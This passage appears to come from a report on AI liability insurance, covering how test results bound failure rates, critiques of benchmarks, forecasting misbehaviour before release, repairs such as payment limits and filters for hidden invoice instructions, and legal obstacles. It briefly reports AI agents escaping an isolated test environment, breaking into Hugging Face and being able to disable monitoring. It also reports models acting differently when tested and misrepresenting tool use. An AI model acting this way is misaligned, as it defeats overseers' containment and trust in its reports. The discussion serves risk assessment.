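The illustrative costs apply only if a computer grades the answers. At a minute each, a person would need about 25 years of full-time work to grade three million answers.

ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. If they had passed every one, the 95% upper bound on their overall failure rate would be about 0.05%. But if the tests were split evenly, each category would have only about 417, and the bound for any one category would be about 0.7%.

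Test results are harder to interpret after repairs. Suppose the chatbot gets 10 of the 5,000 questions wrong, engineers correct those answers, and it then gets a perfect score on the same test. That score is weak evidence of how it would answer other questions, because the engineers knew what the tester would ask. If a failure rate falls from 25% to 2.5% after repairs, an insurer should check whether the second round used new attacks.

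### Why tests differ from real use

The calculation assumes that test questions are independent random draws from what customers will ask, but they rarely are. A tester might write 50 scenarios and have a computer reword each one 100 times. If the chatbot gets either all or none of the versions of a scenario right, the 5,000 questions provide no more information than 50 would, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.06%.

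The test's mix of questions matters too. Suppose the chatbot gives false answers to 2% of questions about discounts and never errs on anything else. If only 20 of the 5,000 test questions are about discounts, it has a 67% chance of a perfect score. But if 5% of customers' questions are about discounts, it will give about 1,000 false answers per million questions, above the supposed limit of 600.

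Testers often deliberately choose prompts that are likely to cause failures. An agent that fails 10% of those tests may fail far less often with ordinary customers. The tests are good for finding faults to repair, but an insurer can't use the 10% failure rate directly to set a price.

A message that gets past a safeguard may be so unusual that a random sample would almost never include it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly or publish it for others to use. The number of losses then depends on how hard attackers look for such messages.

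Small risks also add up when an agent does long tasks. If a payment agent takes 200 steps to process a batch of invoices and has a 0.01% chance of a serious error at each step, about 2% of batches will contain one. Tested on single steps, the agent would pass 99.99% of the time.

### What a failure costs

Like AIUC, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) combines the failure rate with the cost of a failure and the amount of use, so the same test result can imply very different losses.

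Suppose the airline's chatbot and the retailer's payment agent have both passed 5,000 tests, so each could fail up to 0.06% of the time. If the chatbot answers a million questions a year and a false answer costs $20 on average, failures at that rate would cost $12,000 a year. If the payment agent makes 10,000 payments a year, it could send six to the wrong account. At $200,000 each, those would cost $1.2 million. The retailer's insurer therefore needs much stronger evidence than the airline's.

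According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an insurer can estimate the worst losses through red teaming, in which testers attack an AI agent as a hostile outsider would. For example, they might find the most sensitive data it can leak. But the worst failure they find may not be the worst possible. A limit on how much money the agent can move gives a firmer maximum.

Insurers have few past claims to check these estimates against. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models insurance for AI agents, bases its loss amounts on scenarios because "systematic agent-insurance claim histories do not yet exist".

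### Gallagher Re's objection to current tests

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in *Anthropic's Fourth Way* (June 2026) that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose", as quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*.

Its main target is benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists the objections:

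- A model with a high score can still invent facts, make inconsistent decisions or misread instructions.
- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
- Narrow tests encourage developers to build models that behave alike, so that one fault may affect many customers.
- Benchmarks do not measure whether several customers' systems would fail together.
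- People can give a deployed system an effectively infinite variety of inputs.

Scores on some popular benchmarks are also so close to 100% that they can't help an insurer distinguish better risks from worse ones.

Pocock, head of cyber security at the broker Gallagher Re, calls robust evaluation "a critical foundation" for AI insurance. According to Global Reinsurance, the broker wants evaluators to test systems with real inputs, under attack, and again as developers update their models. It also wants them to measure how often systems produce made-up facts and how consistent their decisions are.

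These objections apply more to general benchmarks than to the tests that AIUC or Munich Re run on a particular system. The airline's insurer has little use for a model's score on graduate-level science questions. An insurer could also measure part of the correlation problem by asking several customers' chatbots the same questions. If two chatbots each get 2% wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both miss the same question about 0.04% of the time. If they both miss the same question 1.5% of the time, they probably share a fault.

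The report's title refers to Anthropic's decision to give only vetted partners access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Pocock told Global Reinsurance that insurers cannot meaningfully price a model that nobody can independently evaluate, and might charge extra for the uncertainty. The UK's AI Security Institute did test Mythos and publish its findings, despite the restricted access. But an insurer would probably want to run its own tests, and it might not get the kind of access that nuclear insurers' engineers had when they visited plants.

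Cost may be a smaller obstacle when many customers use the same model. Risk & Insurance reports that running one broad set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. An insurer could spread that cost across every customer using the model, but it would still have to test each customer's own setup.

Joerg Proeve, an insurance consultant, raises a more basic objection in Insurance Thought Leadership. Insurers need to know that a test result predicts how often claims occur, how much they cost, and how losses add up across many customers. He has seen no public demonstration of this. Researchers have made some progress on an earlier step, predicting how a model will behave in use.

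### Do test results predict behaviour in use?

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. The researchers work for OpenAI, so they had access to real ChatGPT conversations. They took conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write another. An AI grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast and compared it with the share after release.

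The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for instance, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. The paper also compares the simulation with a common kind of test, made from prompts that had caused trouble before. When prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

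For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The worst forecast was for replies in which a model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 such replies per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

If claims rose in proportion to failures, an insurer that expected $20,000 of claims and was wrong by a factor of 1.5 would pay between about $13,000 and $30,000, which it could allow for in the premium. An underestimate by a factor of 21 would cost it $420,000. But the calculator habit would probably never lead to a claim, and the study did not measure whether any of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour caused financial losses.

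Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation imperfectly imitated the conditions in which the model worked, such as the tools it used. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect imitation would have reduced their worst error for GPT-5.4 to a factor of about 2.5. In a separate experiment with coding agents, they had another AI model imitate the tools, using saved files and records of earlier tool calls. A model then did little better than chance at telling simulated runs from real ones. Better engineering may therefore fix much of the problem.

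Rare failures are harder to forecast. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The study also left out business customers' traffic and simulated only one reply at a time in ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about an agent that pays invoices. Outsiders can use public conversations instead of OpenAI's private data, but their forecasts would be less accurate. In OpenAI's comparison, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with public data and 1.75 with recent private data. An airline's insurer might do better by replaying old chats between customers and human staff.

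Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use, as one developer acknowledges in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Which past losses could testing have caught?

Even a perfect forecast of a company's own system would not include every AI loss the company might suffer. In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND looked at where harm has occurred so far. They examined insurers' filings, state laws and two public databases, one of AI incidents and one of lawsuits. Hinton (2026) summarizes the results in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

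Of 713 generative AI incidents, 599 (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of 249 generative AI lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Testing a deployer's system would have prevented few of these incidents and lawsuits. As in the Arup fraud, testing the victim's own systems does not stop anyone from making a deepfake. A developer could check whether its video generator refuses to imitate real people, but a fraudster might use another generator. In the training cases, the alleged copying happened before the model was ready to test, although a tester could still check whether the model reproduces protected text.

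That leaves 114 incidents (16%) and 99 lawsuits (40%) as a rough guide to how many cases a deployer's tests might have caught. The true numbers could be higher, because some of the misinformation may have come from mistakes by ordinary chatbots. They could also be lower, because RAND's six causes of harm include misconduct by managers, such as exaggerating what a company's AI can do, which no test of the system would prevent. Tests are better suited to three of the other causes: model errors, security weaknesses, and violations of civil and personal rights, such as discrimination.

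These percentages are a poor guide to insured losses. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) notes that companies that deploy AI barely appear in the data yet. A retailer that quietly repays a client after its AI agent misdirects a payment would probably appear in neither database, while a widely shared fake picture may count as an incident without costing any company money. Insurers' own records may not help much, because insurers often classify AI losses as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026).

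Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply AI insurers with evidence for pricing, coded 357 public incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 to see whether standard cybersecurity measures would have helped prevent them. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, reports that she found no applicable measure in 329 cases and only partial help in the other 28. For example, a password check cannot stop an authorized chatbot from inventing a legal citation.

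AI testing would not necessarily have prevented those 329 incidents. But Kenneally found that harmful outputs, which testers can look for, made up a small share of all incidents and a disproportionate share of the most severe confirmed ones. An insurer that chose its tests by the number of incidents in each category might therefore neglect some of the worst losses.

### Where testing works best

Testing gives the most reliable estimates when errors are fairly common and easy to recognize. If an invoice-screening tool misses 200 of 10,000 past forgeries, its miss rate is about 2%, with a margin of error of only about 0.3 percentage points. An insurer can use that estimate to set a price as long as forgers don't change their methods. Munich Re insures models with measurable errors of this kind.

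Companies need insurance most for rare, expensive failures, which are the hardest to measure. A staged release can help. Suppose the airline first has its chatbot draft replies to 10,000 real questions, and staff check each reply before sending it. Customers choose the questions, so the mix is realistic, and staff can catch mistakes before they harm anyone. If the staff find no false answers, the upper bound on the rate of false answers is 0.03%. The airline could then let the chatbot answer a tenth of its million yearly questions directly. At the upper bound, the chatbot would give 30 false answers in the first year, compared with 300 if it answered every question.

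Monitoring continues the evaluation during the policy period. If 0.06% of a million answers are false and staff review a random 1% of them, their sample will contain about six false answers, so they will almost certainly notice the problem. They would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million answers. Usage records can also help with pricing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers measure how much customers use their systems, since occasionally summarizing a document creates less risk than running a fleet of customer service agents.

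The insurer also needs new tests when the system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading "within days or weeks". Its proposals concern the developers of the most advanced models, but some also make sense for deployers. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would expire if those conditions changed. A new model or a serious incident would trigger another review, while automated checks would monitor for smaller changes. Two of the paper's many contributors, Trout and Dattani, work for AIUC, which sells repeated tests.

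An AI system's behaviour can change even if the developer doesn't release a new model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation.

### What it means to cure an AI system

A title agent can usually clear an old mortgage by recording a release. A company that uses another developer's model usually cannot repair the model, but it can change what the model is allowed to do and add checks around it. The table shows how this might apply to the retailer's payment agent.

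| Cure | Example | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed permissions | The agent cannot pay more than $10,000 or add a new supplier | Someone raises the limit or connects the agent to another account |
| Filter | Software blocks invoices that contain hidden instructions | Attackers find wording that the filter misses |
| Human review | An employee approves large payments | The employee gets busy and stops reading the invoices |
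| Narrower use | The agent handles only routine bills from known suppliers | The retailer gives it more kinds of work |

These cures have drawbacks. A strict filter blocks some genuine invoices, and human review takes up time the agent was supposed to save. After the evaluation, the retailer may remove a cure it finds too inconvenient.

Permissions are the easiest to verify. The agent may receive any number of invoices, but it can use only a limited number of accounts and tools, so an evaluator can check them all, much as a title examiner reads every relevant document. If the bank's software enforces the $10,000 limit, the limit holds even when the model makes a mistake or the developer replaces the model. The agent could still send many smaller payments to the wrong account, so the retailer would also need a daily limit.

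A filter or an instruction to the model is less reliable because its effect depends on how the model and the attackers behave. The retailer would have to retest it after each change.

Whether an evaluation saves an insurer more than it costs can depend on how long repairs last. Suppose the retailer changes its system four times a year and each change has a 10% chance of undoing a repair. About 66% of repairs will survive the year. If 80% of customers also renew their policies, about 52% of the insurer's saving will carry over from each year to the next. The $60,000 evaluation in section 4, which saved $20,000 in its first year, would then save about $42,000 in total. If each change had only a 3% chance of undoing the repair, as might be true of a limit that the bank enforces, the total would be about $68,500, which is more than the evaluation cost.

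## What legal and contractual obstacles face an insurer that requires evaluation?

An insurer can face legal and contractual obstacles even when an evaluation should save it money. Courts may not have decided whether the company behind a harmful system has to pay for the harm. The insurer could be sued over a careless test, and even careful testing could produce evidence against its customer. State law restricts what insurers may offer customers in return for testing, and the developer of the underlying model may refuse to let anyone examine it.

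### Courts have not decided who pays

A liability insurer needs some idea of when its customer will have to pay in order to price or prevent claims sensibly. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), some of whom work for an insurer, describe four ways American law might make someone pay for harm done by AI. One is negligence, which requires proof of carelessness. Another is product liability, under which a seller pays for injuries from a defective product. Courts might also treat some uses of AI as abnormally dangerous, or hold a company responsible for its AI agent as they would for an employee.

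The largest test so far is in San Francisco, where a court issued an order on combining lawsuits against OpenAI (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The group included twelve cases in February, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and encouraged suicide. The table shows four questions that National Law Review considers unsettled.

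| Question | If plaintiffs win the point | If developers win it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product or a service? | Developers pay for defects under product liability law | Victims probably have to prove negligence |
| Does Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what others post, cover chatbots? | Claims about a chatbot's design can proceed | Many claims fail |
| Does the First Amendment protect a chatbot's replies? | Ordinary injury law applies | Most claims fail |
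| Can a language model have a design defect? | Victims can argue that a safer design was possible | Victims struggle to link a reply to any design choice |

Lawyers disagree about what courts have said. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a case about a teenager's suicide. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, a federal judge in Florida called the chatbot app a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the ruling left the question open. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and it settled before trial, so other courts have little to follow. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects chatbots' replies, which would also defeat most negligence claims.

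Developers also dispute that they are liable to victims. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms ten people a year, and each would receive $2 million if they won in court. Perhaps 60% would win under product liability law, 20% under negligence law, and none if the First Amendment protects the chatbot. The developer's insurer would then pay $12 million, $4 million or nothing. A $1 million evaluation that prevented a fifth of the harm would save the insurer $2.4 million, $800,000 or nothing, so it would pay for itself only under product liability law. The insurer could set a price in the middle, but one appeals court ruling might change the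 outcome for all its customers at once, which makes legal uncertainty another source of correlated loss.

The law is clearer for many deployers. An airline that misstates its refund rules, or a company that sends a client's money to the wrong account, faces familiar claims under contract or negligence law. An insurer can also avoid the question of legal liability by paying whenever a system misses an agreed accuracy target, as Munich Re does.

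Title insurers rarely have this problem, because states settled long ago how to rank competing deeds, mortgages and liens. In one exception, the highest court in Massachusetts voided two foreclosures in 2011 because the banks could not show that they had held the mortgages when they foreclosed. The ruling cast doubt on the titles of people who had bought other foreclosed houses. AI insurers have no comparable body of settled law to rely on.

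### Penalties that no insurer will pay

Nine states have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June 2026. Its claims included negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and it sought up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The other eight states sued in October. Nine state courts will consider many of the same claims and could rule on them differently (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

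On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over a cybersecurity evaluation in July, during which the company's agents escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

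California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on what counts as a violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If 80 incidents each counted once against both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If the court counted each of a million customers misled about safety as a violation by both defendants, it would be $5 billion.

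A liability insurer wouldn't pay the penalties or restitution. When the attorney general sues under California's unfair competition law, the state's insurance code forbids insurers to cover either one or to pay for the defence. The lawsuit may well make OpenAI more careful, but it gives an insurer little reason to check how OpenAI contains its agents. A policy might, however, cover a claim for damages by Hugging Face.

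SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, also gives insurers little reason to require evaluation. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The law counts a single incident with more than $1 billion of property damage as catastrophic, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.1% of such a loss. SB 53 does not give victims a general right to claim damages. Insurers would probably benefit most from the published assessments, which may describe a model they cannot examine.

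### Europe treats software as a product

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a company's carelessness caused the harm its AI did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over careless use of AI therefore still depend largely on each country's law.

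The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and therefore AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume a defect. The company also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce, which gives its insurer a reason to test those updates.

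Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. Property and data used only for work do not count. The directive gives an insurer a clearer reason to test a chatbot for harm to consumers, but a business whose payment agent loses $200,000 cannot claim under it.

### The insurer can be liable for a bad inspection

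American law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger, but anyone who starts a rescue must use reasonable care. Courts have extended this idea to safety inspections, so an insurer that inspects a customer's premises may owe a duty of care to the people the inspection is meant to protect, if they or the customer rely on it. Lawyers call a claim for breaching this duty negligent inspection.

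*Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue 2015) found 171 reported cases of this kind against insurers in 41 jurisdictions. Of these, 107 involved insurance for workplace injuries and 33 involved property insurance, often for boilers or other machinery. Insurers lost about as many of the boiler and machinery cases as they won.

Only one case involved product liability insurance, which is the closest of these types to insurance for an AI developer. The customer, Vermeer, made hay balers, and a man's arm had to be amputated after one caught it. Vermeer's insurer had reviewed the machine's design, warning labels and manual and suggested improvements. Vermeer had no safety engineers of its own and had chosen the insurer partly for its advice. The policy said that the insurer owed no duty to anyone over its inspections, but a federal court in Kansas refused to enforce that clause and held that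 the insurer could be liable.

Insurers often argue that they inspect only for their own benefit, to decide whether to offer cover. Courts disagree about that argument and about how much it matters if someone relied on the inspection. Self Funding Magazine (2013) contrasts rulings from Michigan, Georgia and Illinois. In the Illinois case, a construction hoist fell six storeys and killed seven workers. The court rejected the insurer's argument because the insurer had advertised its inspections as a benefit to customers. AI insurers that advertise their testing could have the same difficulty.

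Suppose an insurer tests a warehouse robot and covers its owner for $1 million. The robot then injures a visitor, who wins $5 million. Without the test, the insurer would owe at most $1 million. If a court finds that the insurer tested the robot carelessly, it might also owe some or all of the other $4 million. If the yearly chance of such an accident is 1%, and the insurer then has a 10% chance of being held liable for the full $4 million, testing adds $4,000 a year to its expected costs, or a fifth of a $20,000 premium.

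Some officials at large insurers told Logue that the risk of being sued made them reluctant to get involved in customers' safety decisions. He acknowledges that he cannot verify this without data that insurers won't share. But the insurers that plaintiffs sue most often, in workplace and boiler insurance, are among those that inspect the most, and boiler insurers have inspected for more than a century. The risk probably discourages some inspections, but insurers still inspect when doing so is profitable.

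The threat may also be weaker for AI, because negligent inspection law deals mainly with physical harm. It would apply to the robot, but probably not to a payment agent that sends money to the wrong account. People who lose money because they trusted an inaccurate certificate might have a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation, but courts limit who can bring one.

An insurer can reduce the risk by disclaiming any duty in the policy, and courts in some states routinely enforce such disclaimers. It can also rely on an outside tester that has its own insurance, or ask the applicant to hire one. Logue counted twenty states with statutes that appear to limit these lawsuits, but their scope varies. Maine's protects insurers that provide inspections for property or casualty policies, while California's covers only organizations that inspect workplaces to set insurance rates.

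These protections have drawbacks. A disclaimer tells customers not to rely on the inspection, but an expert's inspection is useful mainly because customers can rely on it. A statute that removes liability leaves the insurer with only the policy limit at stake. Logue would therefore protect insurers only if the customer had enough cover for the risk, because an insurer that had to pay for the whole loss would still have good reason to inspect carefully.

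Title insurers face a similar risk from negligent searches, and some states have reduced it. California law treats the preliminary report a buyer receives before closing as an offer to insure, not as a statement about the condition of the title, so a buyer who suffers a loss must normally claim under the policy. An owner's policy covers the full purchase price, so this arrangement usually comes close to meeting Logue's condition.

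### A failed test is evidence

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. National Law Review expects the plaintiffs suing OpenAI to ask for safety evaluations and red-teaming records. California's complaint already relies on OpenAI's statements about itself. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed 27. Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's finding that its agents could disable monitoring.

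A written test result can therefore help a victim win compensation. The company in section 4 has a payment agent with an 8% yearly chance of harming a client, who would then have a 50% chance of winning compensation. With a $1 million policy, the insurer expects to pay $40,000 a year. Suppose an evaluation finds several faults, the company repairs only some of them, and the findings raise a client's chance of winning to 80%.

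| | Chance of harm | Chance that the client wins | Expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 8% | 50% | $40,000 |
| Evaluation, most faults repaired | 4% | 80% | $32,000 |
| Evaluation, few faults repaired | 6% | 80% | $48,000 |

In the last row, the evaluation makes clients safer but costs the insurer money even if somebody else pays for the testing. This is a reason for the insurer to require repairs as well as a test. Documented repairs can also help the client in court, where a company that never tested its agent may look careless. National Law Review concludes that companies with thorough records of repeated testing will be in a stronger position.

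Lawyers may still prefer to keep the findings secret. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so if an AI agent sent money without approval during a test, a plaintiff can ask the staff about it.

The rules on legal privilege are a poor fit for a test that an insurer requires, because the test's main purpose is to get insurance. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's law firm had arranged the report, but the court found that the bank would have wanted a similar one anyway for business reasons. Giving a privileged report to an insurer can also end the privilege, especially before any claim, when the applicant and the insurer are still negotiating.

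One way around this is to test twice. The company's lawyers first commission private tests to find faults. After engineers repair them, an outside tester evaluates the repaired system and writes a report for the insurer. The insurer gets evidence about the system it will cover, and the worst findings from the private tests may stay confidential.

But then the insurer never learns what the first round found. Suppose 100 applicants do this, and in the first round 40 had agents that paid forged invoices. The insurer would see 100 good reports and might conclude that forged invoices were not a problem. It could not warn later applicants or compare the repairs that lasted with those that failed. Cyber insurers lost similar information when lawyers discouraged written findings after attacks.

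Title searches mostly avoid this problem. Most of what they find is already in public records, and the buyer and lender want to know about it. The agent gives them a list of the defects before the sale, and reading it doesn't weaken anyone's position in court.

### State rules on prices, wording and free services

State-licensed insurers generally have to file their prices and policy wording with the state. Some states require approval before the insurer can start selling, while others allow sales to begin and may object later. Prices must not be excessive, too low to cover claims, or unfairly discriminatory, so the insurer needs a reason to charge similar customers different amounts.

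An insurer that wants to give tested AI systems a 20% discount may have to justify the figure to regulators with hardly any claims data. AIUC also updates its standard every quarter, so an insurer that copied the requirements into its policy might have to refile the wording in dozens of states each time. Referring to the current version of an outside standard in the policy would be simpler, if regulators allow it.

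Many states relax these rules for large commercial customers, and some let underwriters use their judgment to adjust a filed price within set limits. Insurers can also cover unusual risks through the surplus lines market, which is for insurance that licensed insurers don't readily offer. Surplus lines insurers are mostly free to set their own prices and policy wording. Lloyd's underwriters, who back some AI policies, do much of their American business this way. Surplus lines customers usually aren't protected by the state funds that pay claims when an insurer fails.

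Anti-rebating laws are another obstacle. Most states have long prohibited insurers and agents from offering customers valuable extras that the policy doesn't mention, to stop them from secretly favouring some customers or giving away money needed for claims. A free AI evaluation could count as such an extra.

In 2020, the NAIC changed its model law on rebates, and many states have adopted similar exceptions. Under the model law, an insurer can provide a free or discounted service if the service relates to the cover, helps to prevent losses and is offered fairly. If the insurer lacks evidence that the service works, it can run a trial for up to a year. The cost must be reasonable compared with the customer's premium or cover. A $500 automated test would probably qualify if the premium were $5,000, but a $60,000 evaluation might not if the premium were $20,000. The insurer could avoid the problem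 by making the evaluation a condition of cover and having the applicant pay for it.

Title insurers face the same kinds of rules, sometimes stricter ones. Texas, for example, sets the premium every title insurer must charge. This hardly affects prevention, because title insurers normally search the title before issuing a policy and don't need to offer a discount to get a buyer to accept the search.

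### Can insurers agree to require the same test?

If one insurer requires a difficult evaluation, its customers can go to a competitor that doesn't. Insurers could prevent this by agreeing that they will all require it, but federal antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A company that failed the evaluation, or a rival testing firm, could complain that the insurers had combined to shut it out.

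The McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945 partly exempts the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California*, states accused insurers and reinsurers of conspiring to narrow the coverage in standard general liability policies. The Supreme Court let part of the case continue in 1993. It distinguished between agreeing on a policy's terms and refusing unrelated business to force someone to accept those terms. By that reasoning, insurers that jointly required a test for AI cover would face less antitrust risk than insurers that refused to sell fire insurance to anyone who hadn't passed it.

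Even the first kind of agreement might fall outside the exemption, as happened in title insurance. In the 1980s the Federal Trade Commission accused several of the largest title insurers of fixing the fees for title searches. It argued that title searches were a separate service from the business of insurance, and a federal appeals court eventually agreed. The insurers also argued that state regulation shielded them from antitrust law, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1992 for two states whose regulators had not actively supervised the fees. A court could easily decide that AI testing is also separate from the business of insurance, particularly if insurers agreed on its price or on who could do it.

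Insurers can still cooperate in less risky ways. They can jointly pay for research and publish the results, as car insurers do with crash tests. An independent body can also write a standard, with each insurer deciding for itself whether to use it. These arrangements only partly solve the original problem, because a competitor can still sell cover without a test.

### A model the insurer cannot open

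Weil and colleagues expected most companies to get their AI agents from a few model developers. The airline in the earlier examples can let its insurer read its chatbot's instructions, permissions and records. But the airline usually doesn't know how the developer trained the model, what the developer's tests found, or when the next update will change the model's behaviour, so it can't share this information with the insurer.

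The insurer can still send the chatbot thousands of questions and study the answers. But adversarial testing involves trying to get past a model's safeguards, which developers' terms often forbid, so the tester may need the developer's permission. A large customer might negotiate a right to see test results or receive notice of updates, but a small retailer has to accept the standard terms. In the European Union, banks and insurers must already obtain inspection and audit rights from technology companies that support their critical functions.

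Those terms often cap the developer's liability, as OpenAI's do. Suppose a company uses a developer's model to run an agent that pays its clients' bills. The company pays the developer $40,000 a year, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. The company caps its own liability to its clients at $500,000 and has a $1 million insurance policy with a $25,000 deductible. An update to the model causes errors that cost the clients $1.2 million.

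The clients recover $500,000 from the company, of which its insurer pays $475,000. The insurer then claims against the developer in the company's place, but can recover only $40,000. The table's figures apply only if every limit holds and the insurer keeps what it recovers.

| Who bears the loss | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The clients | $700,000 | 58% |
| The company that deployed the agent | $25,000 | 2% |
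| The company's insurer | $435,000 | 36% |
| The developer | $40,000 | 3% |

Only the developer can repair the model, but it bears the second-smallest share of the loss. The insurer stands to lose much more and has no contract with the developer, so in practice it can require controls around the agent, such as payment limits, or exclude losses from faults in the model. The clients might try to sue the developer directly, but American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract with each other. If the agent had controlled a machine and injured someone, the limits in these contracts would generally not bind the victim.

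Title insurers have better access and more leverage than AI insurers. They need no one's permission to read the county's records, and their agents can pay off the seller's old debts from the sale money.

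## What changes would let insurers require evaluation?

An AI insurer that demands a difficult test may lose the customer, and AI insurance has no equivalent of the mortgage lenders who insist on title insurance. Some proposals would create similar pressure through laws or contracts, while others would give insurers data, expertise or capital that they can't easily get on their own.

Some of the people making these proposals stand to gain from them. Trout of AIUC led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose many contributors include staff of insurers, brokers and AI developers. Some industry figures call its warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

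### Making developers buy insurance

In his 2025 article, Trout compares two laws that would require AI companies to carry liability insurance. A broad mandate would apply to many developers and deployers, with coverage limits of about $100 million. It would let insurers write exclusions and let companies choose any insurer. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business, because a new market brings them claims data as well as premiums. He expects them to keep prices down, do only some modelling in advance and wait to see what claims arrive. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which have little independence from their owners.

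He prefers a narrow mandate for the few frontier developers. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon. The insurer would need a high credit rating and could not be a captive. Because its first claim might cost $2 billion, the insurer would have good reason to study and inspect its customers beforehand.

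No insurer sells such a policy today. Trout thinks, based on his conversations with insurers, that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. If those rates applied to a $2 billion limit, each developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year, which could fund a great deal of testing.

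Trout would therefore have the government encourage developers to form a mutual. If they refused, the government could make insurers offer the cover together through a joint underwriting association. The nuclear industry has both kinds of insurer. Power companies own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and ordinary insurers run the liability pool that inspects plants. The members of an AI mutual could lend it engineers who understand the models, which might overcome developers' refusal to let an outside insurer examine their systems.

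However, a mutual's members would compete fiercely, and each might hesitate to reveal its faults to an insurer that its rivals helped run. They might also all want an easy test. Trout replies that a mutual is independent enough because no single policyholder controls its board, but the members could still weaken the test together. He also relies on the insurance exemption from antitrust law, but the title insurers' defeat over search fees suggests that a court might not apply the exemption to joint testing.

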